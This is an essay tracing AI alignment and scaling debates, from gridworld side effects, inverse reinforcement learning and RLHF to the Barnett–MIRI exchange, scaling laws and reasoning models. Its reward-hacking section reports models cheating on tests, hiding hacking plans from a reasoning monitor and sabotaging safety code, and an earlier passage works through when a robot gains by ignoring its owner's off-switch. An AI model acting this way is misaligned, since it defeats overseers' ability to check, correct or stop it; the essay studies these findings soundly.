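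In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of eight small grid worlds. In each, the agent receives a reward, while a separate hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Standard learning algorithms took the short route, which was almost inevitable because the reward didn't depend on the box and the agents had no other way to learn that it mattered. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) states the general requirement that, to avoid side effects, an agent has to know the value of everything around it relative to its task, including things its reward doesn't cover.

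A second group of methods tried to infer the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. Many functions fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal, so the method needs further assumptions to choose among them. People also make mistakes, so their behaviour doesn't always show what they want. Someone who loses at chess, for instance, probably wasn't trying to lose. Soares objected that behaviour and observations can leave out what matters. Suppose an operator asks a machine to hide a friend from danger. The machine could abandon the friend, report success and spend the savings on the operator, who would seem happier with the result.

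In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the robot works with the human it observes. The two play a game with one shared reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; θ), where *a*ₕ is the human's action, *a*ᵣ is the robot's, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot keeps a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the human, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask questions.

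This is attractive for safety because an uncertain robot can have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it thinks a plan has an even chance of being worth +10 or −6 to its owner. On average, going ahead is worth 2, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 5 if the owner stops the plan whenever it is bad. But if the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.84 and waiting is worth at most 9.90. If the owner mistakenly stops one good plan in twenty, waiting is worth only about 9.4, so the robot does better by ignoring the owner. Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned all it can from people, it no longer has a reason to defer to them, even though it may have learned the wrong thing.

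In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. A designer who has only seen grass and dirt won't mention lava, so a robot that encounters lava should treat its reward as uninformative there and go around. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* credits this method with avoiding side effects to some degree.

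These methods were clever responses to a real difficulty, but in all the examples the agent starts out knowing nothing about vases, boxes or lava. The methods depended on that assumption, which was reasonable in 2016, when the best reinforcement learners had been trained entirely inside a video game.

### What language models learned

A network that predicts text well has to predict what people write about broken vases, abandoned friends and mothers in burning buildings, even though nobody labelled these passages with values. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. Some of those scenarios may have been in the training data, and the people were mostly American, so the figure overstates how closely the model matches people in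 general. Even so, a model like this can suspect that brains matter without first asking people a long series of questions about irrelevant details such as the wind.

A model that can predict what people would say won't necessarily do what they ask. GPT-3, given an instruction, might continue with a list of similar instructions, since text on the internet often does. OpenAI addressed this with RLHF, which grew partly out of the *Concrete Problems* programme. Amodei and colleagues had suggested training a model to predict the reward when checking every result was impractical. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others taught a simulated figure to do a backflip without having to define one. They used about 900 human judgements comparing short video clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

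InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in early 2022, applied the method to GPT-3 in three steps. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations. Then the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score *r* such that

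P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

A one-point lead means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. It subtracted a penalty from the score when an answer became much more likely than it had been after the first step, because a model that changes too much produces answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

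Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Reinforcement learning for the larger InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, which suggests that most of what the raters wanted was already in the pretrained network and further training only had to bring it out. These results don't show that InstructGPT had good values. When users explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did, because it was better at following instructions.

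Researchers working on side-effect penalties and reward inference had lost their main reason for assuming that a machine starts with no information about what people value. They can fairly reply that a model that can describe a vase's value may still break the vase when its task rewards speed, so a penalty that works regardless of what the model is inclined to do is still useful. But someone starting in 2023 would more naturally have tried telling the agent to leave everything else as it found it.

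### Barnett's challenge to MIRI

In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's leaders should concede part of the point. On his reading, they had said it was hard both to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does and to get an AI to maximise it. He thought GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first problem, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a reasonable answer, and it generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said.

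Barnett distinguished between a mind that understands human values but might lie about them or stay silent, and a function that people can query. He thought people now had something close to such a function. He didn't think MIRI had ever expected a superintelligent AI to be ignorant of human values, and he didn't argue that GPT-4 cared about them or that alignment was easy.

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. He argued that getting something into an AI's predictions is straightforward in principle, but getting it into the AI's preferences is not. In his view, the complexity of value mattered because it made what had to be put into those preferences large and easy to get slightly wrong. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual-motion machine, which might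 be a real improvement but wouldn't remove the obstacle to building one.

In a narrower reply, Nate Soares put "picking something worth optimizing for" at less than a fifth of the alignment problem, so most of the problem would remain even if Barnett were entirely right. He also denied that ordinary moral competence solves this part. He thought it was easy to know to call an ambulance for a woman in labour, but hard to find concepts that stay good when something very powerful optimises for them.

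Suppose a judge scores equally good plans with random errors that follow a bell curve, and an AI picks the plan with the highest score. With ten plans, the winner's score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. With a million, it will be nearly 5 too high, so a wider search selects more strongly for the judge's mistakes. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found the corresponding pattern in 2022 when they optimised text against reward models. The score kept climbing, but quality, as measured by a larger model standing in for people, rose at first and then fell.

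Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early, but asked how this would help anyone control a superintelligence. MIRI's defenders pointed out that a program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Critics replied that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model's understanding is part of the system that makes the decisions. One critic suggested making AI systems reason in text that people could read, an approach developers have since come to rely on.

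### What the old texts support

The 2015 and 2017 texts support MIRI on the difference between knowing and caring. Soares wrote in 2015 that a system clever enough to work out its makers' intentions would not be compelled to follow them, just as people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraception. In notes to the 2017 talk, he responded to the suggestion that an advanced AI would simply understand English instructions. He wrote that its knowledge of language could be part of its model of the world without affecting its objective. Both statements were made years before GPT-4, so this part of the defence isn't hindsight.

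Yudkowsky also reasonably objects, in a note he added to the essay in May 2024, to people citing the burning building as proof that he expected machines to misunderstand human values. He points out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI and understands nothing.

Other texts are harder to reconcile with the claim that specification was never a main difficulty. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 introduction to the subject, retells the Outcome Pump story as a picture of advanced AI. It warns that a mind which didn't evolve with us "won't share our common sense" and "wouldn't know what not to do". Someone asking it for a cake would have to tell it to leave out squid and gamma radiation. This warning is about knowledge, as were Soares's worry about the machine that asks about wind and his remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human is "no easy task". In notes from around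 2015, Yudkowsky described conveying a limited task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, as easier than conveying all of morality but "still difficult".

MIRI seems to have expected machines to understand people only shortly before they became superintelligent. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a commenter's line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If the two had come close together, nobody would have had time to use machines' understanding to prepare for superintelligence, and it would hardly have mattered whether an author distinguished them. Understanding came years earlier, so people had a machine judge they could query while they could still correct it.

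Barnett is therefore right that one problem MIRI listed proved easier than its writings suggested, at least up to the standard of an ordinary person. His case is weaker if that standard was never enough. In 2008 Yudkowsky had described the problem as communicating a category, "good", whose borderline cases people would themselves have to argue about, and answers as good as an ordinary person's don't settle those cases. By the tests for a settled question, this one is partly settled, because machines can learn everyday human judgement from text without anyone having to specify it. GPT-4 couldn't show whether that judgement would survive a superintelligent search, or whether training makes a model care about it.

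Neither side made it easy to judge who was right about the rest. Barnett asked for an example of something humans can do that language models would still fail at by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text up to 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it proposes an indirect approach, such as having the machines work out what people would want if they knew more. He admitted that this test was only loosely related to the ability in question.

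More recently, the pessimists have put less weight on specification. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the central concern of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is that training may produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn reward, and that these could lead to catastrophe once the system is more powerful or its circumstances change. The essay takes the concern seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky does.

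### Reward hacking returns

Since late 2024, developers have trained their leading models heavily by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. This made the models much better at reasoning. It also brought back the hand-written reward, because a set of software tests is a short, incomplete formal description of what somebody wants.

In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had hacked its reward in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks where it could see the scoring code, and in under 1% on a broader set of mostly software tasks. When asked to write a faster program for a graphics chip, o3 searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned that, and disabled the mechanism that made the timing accurate. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this sort of behaviour matched the user's intentions,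 and it answered no every time.

Barnett had written in 2023 that he didn't expect near-future AI to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron, or at anything functionally similar. He was right that misunderstanding the user would not be the cause of such failures, since o3 could tell what the user wanted. But its behaviour was close to the broom's, and "it knows but doesn't care" is a decent first description of it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably count that in their favour. It is weaker evidence for their larger claim, because the hacking has an ordinary explanation, which is that training rewarded passing tests and cheating was sometimes a way to pass.

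In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had proposed trip wires, which are loopholes that developers plant to see whether an agent uses them. ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published in October 2025, applies this idea to programming tasks. Its tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists models' growing tendency to exploit loopholes in evaluations as one reason safety testing has become harder.

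In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker used one language model to monitor another for reward hacking during training. The monitor caught 95% of the hacking when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers also penalised the model for reasoning about hacking, it learned to avoid the penalty by leaving its plans out of its reasoning, and kept hacking.

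In November 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model information about ways to hack programming tasks and trained it on tasks where those hacks worked. It learned to use them, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they had it work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

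The most effective remedy they found was to add a line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model went on hacking, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The reward stayed the same, but the new line changed what hacking meant. This works only because language models start this training with so much human judgement, and it would have made no sense for a gridworld agent, which can't read. The model still cheats, so the developers still have to write better tests.

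## 2020–2026: Would scaling keep working?

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable weights) as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had reason to expect the larger model to perform better, because its researchers had measured how performance improved with size in smaller models. The idea that AI would keep improving as models got larger, perhaps until it reached general AI, came to be called the scaling hypothesis.

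People who argued about the scaling hypothesis often had different claims in mind. The most modest is that a model's prediction error keeps falling as developers add parameters, data and compute. A stronger claim is that useful abilities also keep growing. The strongest is that pretraining alone is enough to reach general AI. The first two claims are settled for the range of models built so far. Developers stopped relying on pretraining alone before anyone found out whether it was enough.

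### The laws of 2020 and 2022

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When a model had plenty of data and training time, its loss depended on its number of parameters *N* by a simple power law:

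*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Doubling *N* cuts the loss by about 5%, since 2^−0.076 is about 0.95. Similar laws held for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050 if developers divided the compute well between a larger model and more data. With that exponent, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much.

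These returns were poor but very regular. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the network's shape hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends bending, though they noted that performance "must flatten out eventually", since loss can't go below zero.

They also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Other companies built very large models on this pattern. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, but DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens, the same number used for GPT-3.

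This advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule (how quickly the weights are adjusted over a run) in all their runs, so models measured partway through looked worse than they would have with a schedule set for a shorter run. Many of their models were also too small to reveal a slight curve in the trend.

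Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a new formula with a separate term for data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because people's next words are never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having a limited model and limited data. The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The researchers tested their advice by building Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data. The formula gives these values:

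| Model | Parameters (*N*) | Tokens (*D*) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so Chinchilla used nearly twice as much as GPT-3. Gopher is the fairer comparison because it used about as much compute as Chinchilla. Most of the avoidable loss in GPT-3 and Gopher came from too little data. With these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would only have reached a loss of 1.94, the same as Chinchilla reached with 70 billion parameters.

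*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants by reconstructing 240 of the data points from a published chart and finding a better fit. The original software had stopped searching too early, as one of DeepMind's lead researchers later confirmed. The new constants barely change the estimates for models that already existed, giving 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for Chinchilla. But they raise *E* from 1.69 to 1.82, which leaves Chinchilla 0.16 above the floor instead of 0.25. So two good fits to much the same data can differ by more than a third on how much room remains for improvement.

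### What the formula leaves out

The formula predicts loss, but people buy models for what they can do. Chinchilla's loss was 1.94 and Gopher's was 1.99, which means Chinchilla gave the right token about 6% more probability. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, up from Gopher's 60.0%. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to score only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. Yet Chinchilla did worse than Gopher at college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and a test of moral scenarios. Nobody could have predicted the overall rise or these declines from the two losses.

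The formula also has no term for data quality, reinforcement learning, or the compute a model uses while answering. Its constants apply to one collection of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so a loss that another company measures on other text isn't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that there is no accepted explanation of why the loss follows a power law. Anyone who extrapolates beyond the largest model yet trained is therefore relying on a very good pattern without a theory of when it should fail.

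### The case for a wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, argued in a March 2022 article called "Deep learning is hitting a wall" that predicting words isn't the same as comprehension, so scaling laws for word prediction don't guarantee progress in comprehension. He also compared scaling laws to Moore's law, the trend in computer chips that held for decades and then arguably slowed. Two months later Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, took the opposite view: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

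The sceptics' best technical argument was that developers could run short of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion on about 216 trillion, over 150 times as many as Chinchilla. People don't write new text nearly fast enough to meet that demand. If a developer had run out of useful text at 1.4 trillion tokens, the original formula implies that its models' loss could not have fallen below about 1.85, however many chips it bought.

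By late 2024 some of the industry's leaders sounded doubtful. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said in November that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the scaling laws were empirical observations and that some scepticism was healthy.

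In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had used nearly ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. That same month, xAI released Grok 3, which had used 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still made elementary mistakes. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch's estimate, whereas earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before.

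Many researchers outside the companies agreed with the sceptics. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI, according to TechSpot.

This is good evidence of what academic researchers believed, but weaker evidence about AI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that 67% of the respondents worked in academia, where few people can run large experiments. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, and AAAI (2025) warns readers about this self-selection. The question about general AI could have a similar problem. It was also broad enough that people with very different forecasts could answer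 "unlikely", whether they expected a new idea to be necessary as well as scale or expected nothing to work for a long time.

*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a 2025 forum post, argued that if the success of pretraining had persuaded someone that general AI was close, its failure should persuade them that general AI was further away. The author had the impression that people who now thought pretraining was mostly exhausted hadn't changed their forecasts nearly as much as they should have, but the post didn't try to measure this.

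It was right about what would follow from a stall, but it was less clear whether scaling had stalled. A commenter replied that the models that made GPT-4.5 look unimpressive had probably used about a third as much compute as it had. Companies were planning to reach 120 to 250 times GPT-4.5's compute by 2028–2030, and the result of a threefold increase is weak evidence of what an increase that large would do.

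### A shortage of chips

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article from autumn 2025, offers a more mundane explanation for the slowdown. To continue the old trend, OpenAI would have had to use about 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain GPT-5. By You's estimate, this would have tied up around half of the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. He called that "pretty irresponsible". Researchers had also found ways to improve a model after pretraining that took less compute, so they pursued those first.

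This explanation and the wall theory made different predictions. If developers had only run short of chips, pretraining would improve again once new data centres opened. If they had run out of data, or reached the end of the power law, the new data centres would mostly be wasted. You didn't expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, so a slow recovery would still fit the chip explanation.

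### Reasoning models

The cheaper method was to train models to reason, using the same reinforcement learning on checkable problems that brought back reward hacking. A model writes out many attempts at each problem, and training favours the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Over many problems, the model learns to split a task into parts, check its work and start again when an approach fails. It then does better on new problems when users let it write for longer. OpenAI released the first widely used model of this kind, o1, in September 2024.

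Marcus doubted that this would be enough. In February 2025 he pointed out that developers mostly demonstrated their reasoning models on mathematics and code, where they could generate unlimited checked examples, and he didn't expect the method to work well in the open-ended real world. The models also still made up facts and were expensive to run. These were sensible objections, and the dependence on checkable answers still limits the method. But he also wrote that companies were making only "mild improvements", and this soon stopped being true of mathematics and programming, where reasoning models improved fastest.

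Other companies copied the method within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek published most of the details of its version, so anyone with a good pretrained model could add reasoning to it at little extra cost. A second way of turning compute into ability had appeared just as gains from pretraining seemed to be slowing, which was a serious problem for anyone who had expected a pretraining wall to give the world more time.

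### Pretraining recovers

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3. Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training. He said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the company had seen, and that he saw no limits ahead. An executive's praise for his company's product is weak evidence by itself, and better pretraining doesn't necessarily mean larger-scale pretraining. But outside observers said Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 were probably the first models to use a lot more pretraining compute than GPT-4 to become more capable. One estimated the increase at 8 to 15 times.

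Much better evidence came a year later. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He measured them all on the same text, taken from OpenAI's own code, which the models hadn't seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. By 2026 OpenAI had gone below 0.8, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

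Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then seven times as fast from February 2026, at about 0.156 a year. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as the first real confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining had not plateaued. Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study and later co-founded Anthropic, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time.

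The same record shows that OpenAI's loss fell slowly from 2022 to 2025. The sceptics who thought in late 2024 that pretraining had slowed were therefore right about the slowdown, but they were wrong to think that pretraining had reached a limit.

### Was it scale?

OpenAI's figures show loss by date, so they can't show how much of the drop came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently.

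Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows more clearly what scale does when the method stays the same. Magic, a small AI company, trained four models with the same recipe, each with about ten times the compute of the last. On private code, their errors were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte (another measure of prediction error). The error fell every time, but the last tenfold increase reduced it by less than half as much as the one before. The company also matched the leading open model from DeepSeek with about one-fiftieth of the compute. So in this case scaling worked, but a better recipe helped more than another tenfold increase in compute.

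Better data seems to account for much of the gain in training efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer datasets made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. This helps explain why the argument that scaling would hit a wall for lack of data failed. It was based on the number of tokens, but developers got more out of each one by choosing and cleaning them better. However, Patel and Han's largest runs used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 30,000 times less than GPT-3, so the balance could be different for the largest models.

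The claim that error keeps falling with scale easily passes the tests for a settled question. Kaplan and colleagues published it in 2020, when their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. It has since held for far larger models, although the exact formula needed correcting twice. No experiment can show that it will hold forever, and nobody serious says it will.

The claim about useful abilities has also held up, though less precisely. As loss has fallen, models have improved at reasoning, mathematics and programming, but there is still no formula for predicting a model's abilities from its loss.

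### How much came from pretraining?

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures to compare GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The loss measures only pretraining, so a developer can improve a model a great deal without changing its loss.

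In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much of the progress in models that anyone can download comes after pretraining. Ivanov compared reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same loss, and found that their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts whether the figure carries over to the leading closed models. If it does, pretraining accounts for roughly half of recent progress and everything after it for the other half.

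The second half is in dispute, because a reasoning model has had extra training and also writes much longer answers. In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that most of the gains came from the longer answers. That would greatly affect costs, because a company pays for training once but for inference compute every time somebody asks a question. If each further improvement needed several times more inference, the best AI might be too expensive for most uses.

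Critics made two good replies. First, developers can have a model think for a long time, keep its best answers and train the next model on them, so that an ability that takes a lot of computation one year takes little the next. Second, public comparisons can't properly separate the causes, because companies usually change the pretrained model, the later training and the test conditions at once. A clear answer would require a company to test several generations of models with the same inference budget and publish the results.

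The answer also matters for Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss and go past each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If Ivanov's estimate applied to closed models, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and Anthropic is worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

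The evidence indicates that developers did not make progress through pretraining alone, and Marcus deserves credit for saying early that it would not be enough. This is much weaker evidence about what pretraining could have achieved with enough time and money, because developers found something cheaper and nobody tested how far pretraining could go.

Believers in scaling now often count reinforcement learning and inference compute as further kinds of scaling. This amendment is fair as long as the new kinds lead to predictions that could fail, and for a while they have. It can still look like the sort of repair Popper complained about, since the scaling laws of 2020 covered neither. But someone who uses "scaling" for every improvement that takes a lot of computing makes the hypothesis almost impossible to refute.

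A larger question is whether the existing kind of deep learning will reach general AI with more compute, data and gradual improvement, or whether general AI needs a fundamentally new approach. This question remains open, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". Some sceptics also doubt that current systems could invent the new approach. That makes their view easier to test, because AI systems that contributed an important new design would count against it.

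### Plans that needed a stall

Plans built on long timelines depended on every route to advanced AI being slow, so a stall in pretraining alone would not have been enough. Reasoning models showed that progress could be fast by another route.

The simplest such plan was to wait. According to AAAI's report, the field had been through several "winters", when funding collapsed after researchers promised too much. AI researchers learned to leave speculation about the distant future to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. This was reasonable when general AI seemed fifty years away and nobody knew what it would look like. Researchers could expect the problem to become clearer while there was still plenty of time to work on it, but much of that time had passed before it did.

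Plans to build the field over decades had a similar weakness. Around 2019, the researcher Wei Dai published a list of philosophical problems that bear on alignment, such as how to make decisions and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Dai hoped that as advanced AI came closer, a good fraction of the world's philosophers would start working on these problems on their own, or that society would ask them to and give them the time they needed. Six years later, Dai had received some friendly comments but knew of no concrete work that had followed.

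Slow plans suffer most when forecasts of general AI shorten. If there is a 5% chance each year that general AI arrives, a ten-year project has a 60% chance of finishing first, and a two-year project has a 90% chance. If the yearly chance rises to 20%, the two-year project's chance of finishing first falls by less than a third, to 64%, while the ten-year project's falls by more than four-fifths, to 11%.

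Early in 2025, a call circulated for people in AI safety and governance to re-evaluate their work. One of the main reasons it gave was shorter forecasts. By its account, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's median estimate for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs had fallen to six to eight years, at least five years sooner than her 2023 estimate. It also cited reasoning models, DeepSeek, investment in data centres and the new Trump administration, and concluded that many existing governance strategies were obsolete.

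It advised discounting any plan that needed several years of work, such as security strong enough to stop a determined state from stealing a model, if that was still five years off. It also gave less weight to export controls on chips, which might not have time to take effect, and to hopes that the United States would copy European rules. It favored public communication, demonstrations of dangerous abilities, jobs inside the leading companies and policies designed for the government then in office.

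The call was right to ask what a plan would achieve within a few years, and right that a slowdown in pretraining was no reason to relax. It also argued that a 30% chance of general AI within four years could be enough to make that case the top priority, because those years come first and preparing for them often does little harm in the longer run. The claim about the longer run is the weakest part of the argument. A student who leaves a doctorate to run a publicity campaign can't easily go back, and an organisation that designs everything for one president may have few allies under the next. The call partly recognised this, and warned against alienating the American left in case there was more time.

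Several of its conclusions also had little to do with scaling. Someone who expected general AI in 2050 would still have needed a new plan for Washington in 2025. Planners can easily attribute all such changes to "short timelines" and then reverse the wrong ones if forecasts lengthen again.

### Long-term work that keeps its value

Some long projects produce useful results before they are finished. A ten-year programme to train AI policy specialists has trained some useful people by its third year, whereas a ten-year programme to prove one theorem may have produced nothing by then. A law drafted in advance can be used when an accident or an election makes politicians want one and they no longer have years to write it. Work of this kind is worth doing under both the old forecasts and the new ones, though under the new ones the people doing it may have to finish a rough version first.

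Long projects that are useful only once finished are now mostly a hedge. They are worth a few people's time because informed people still think current methods could stop improving before they produce general AI.

Another possibility is to prepare work for AI systems to finish. A philosopher who had moved into AI safety told Dai that the problems on the list were probably too hard to solve before advanced AI arrived, but that AI assistants could later speed up philosophy enormously by mapping out every position, objection and reply. Dai answered that such a map would grow exponentially, and that people who had read the same arguments already came to different conclusions, so someone would still have to judge which lines of argument were worth following. Dai added that many people in a hurry would let the AI decide.

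Dai has since settled on the smaller goal of explaining the problems clearly enough for AI researchers and politicians to see that they are unsolved. That takes months instead of decades. It would help both people who want AI to do the philosophy, because they would know what to ask for, and people who think the difficulty is a reason to slow down.

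## 2012–2026: Would neural networks need symbolic parts?

Gary Marcus's doubts about scaling grew out of an older argument about what neural networks lack. Symbolic AI, an early leading approach, stores knowledge as explicit statements and rules, such as "a daughter is a child", and uses logic to draw conclusions from them. Neural networks overtook it in the early 2010s, but some researchers still thought the networks would need symbolic parts to go much further, a combination called neurosymbolic AI.

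People often confuse two claims in this argument. The strong claim is that neural networks can't reason abstractly without built-in symbolic machinery. The weak claim is that good AI systems will also use programs and logic. A network that could prove hard theorems by itself would refute the strong claim without affecting the weak one.

### What Marcus thought was missing

In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus argued that a mind needs to work with variables, as algebra does. Someone who understands *f* = *ma* can apply it to any mass and acceleration, including ones they have never seen. Marcus accepted that neurons can do this, since brains are made of them, but he rejected the idea that a network could simply learn from examples without any machinery for handling variables.

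In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus describes an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could then copy some even numbers they hadn't seen but failed on every odd number, for instance giving 14 for 15. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the output unit for that digit had learned to stay off whatever the input was. Making the networks larger didn't help. Marcus concluded that networks could fill in gaps between their examples but couldn't go beyond them.

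Marcus traced many of deep learning's later problems to the same weakness. If you hear that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, you know at once whether you have one, but deep learning worked best with thousands or millions of examples. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus compared deep learning to a power screwdriver, which is useful but doesn't replace hammers and wrenches. He wanted to keep using it for perception and join it to symbolic systems for inference.

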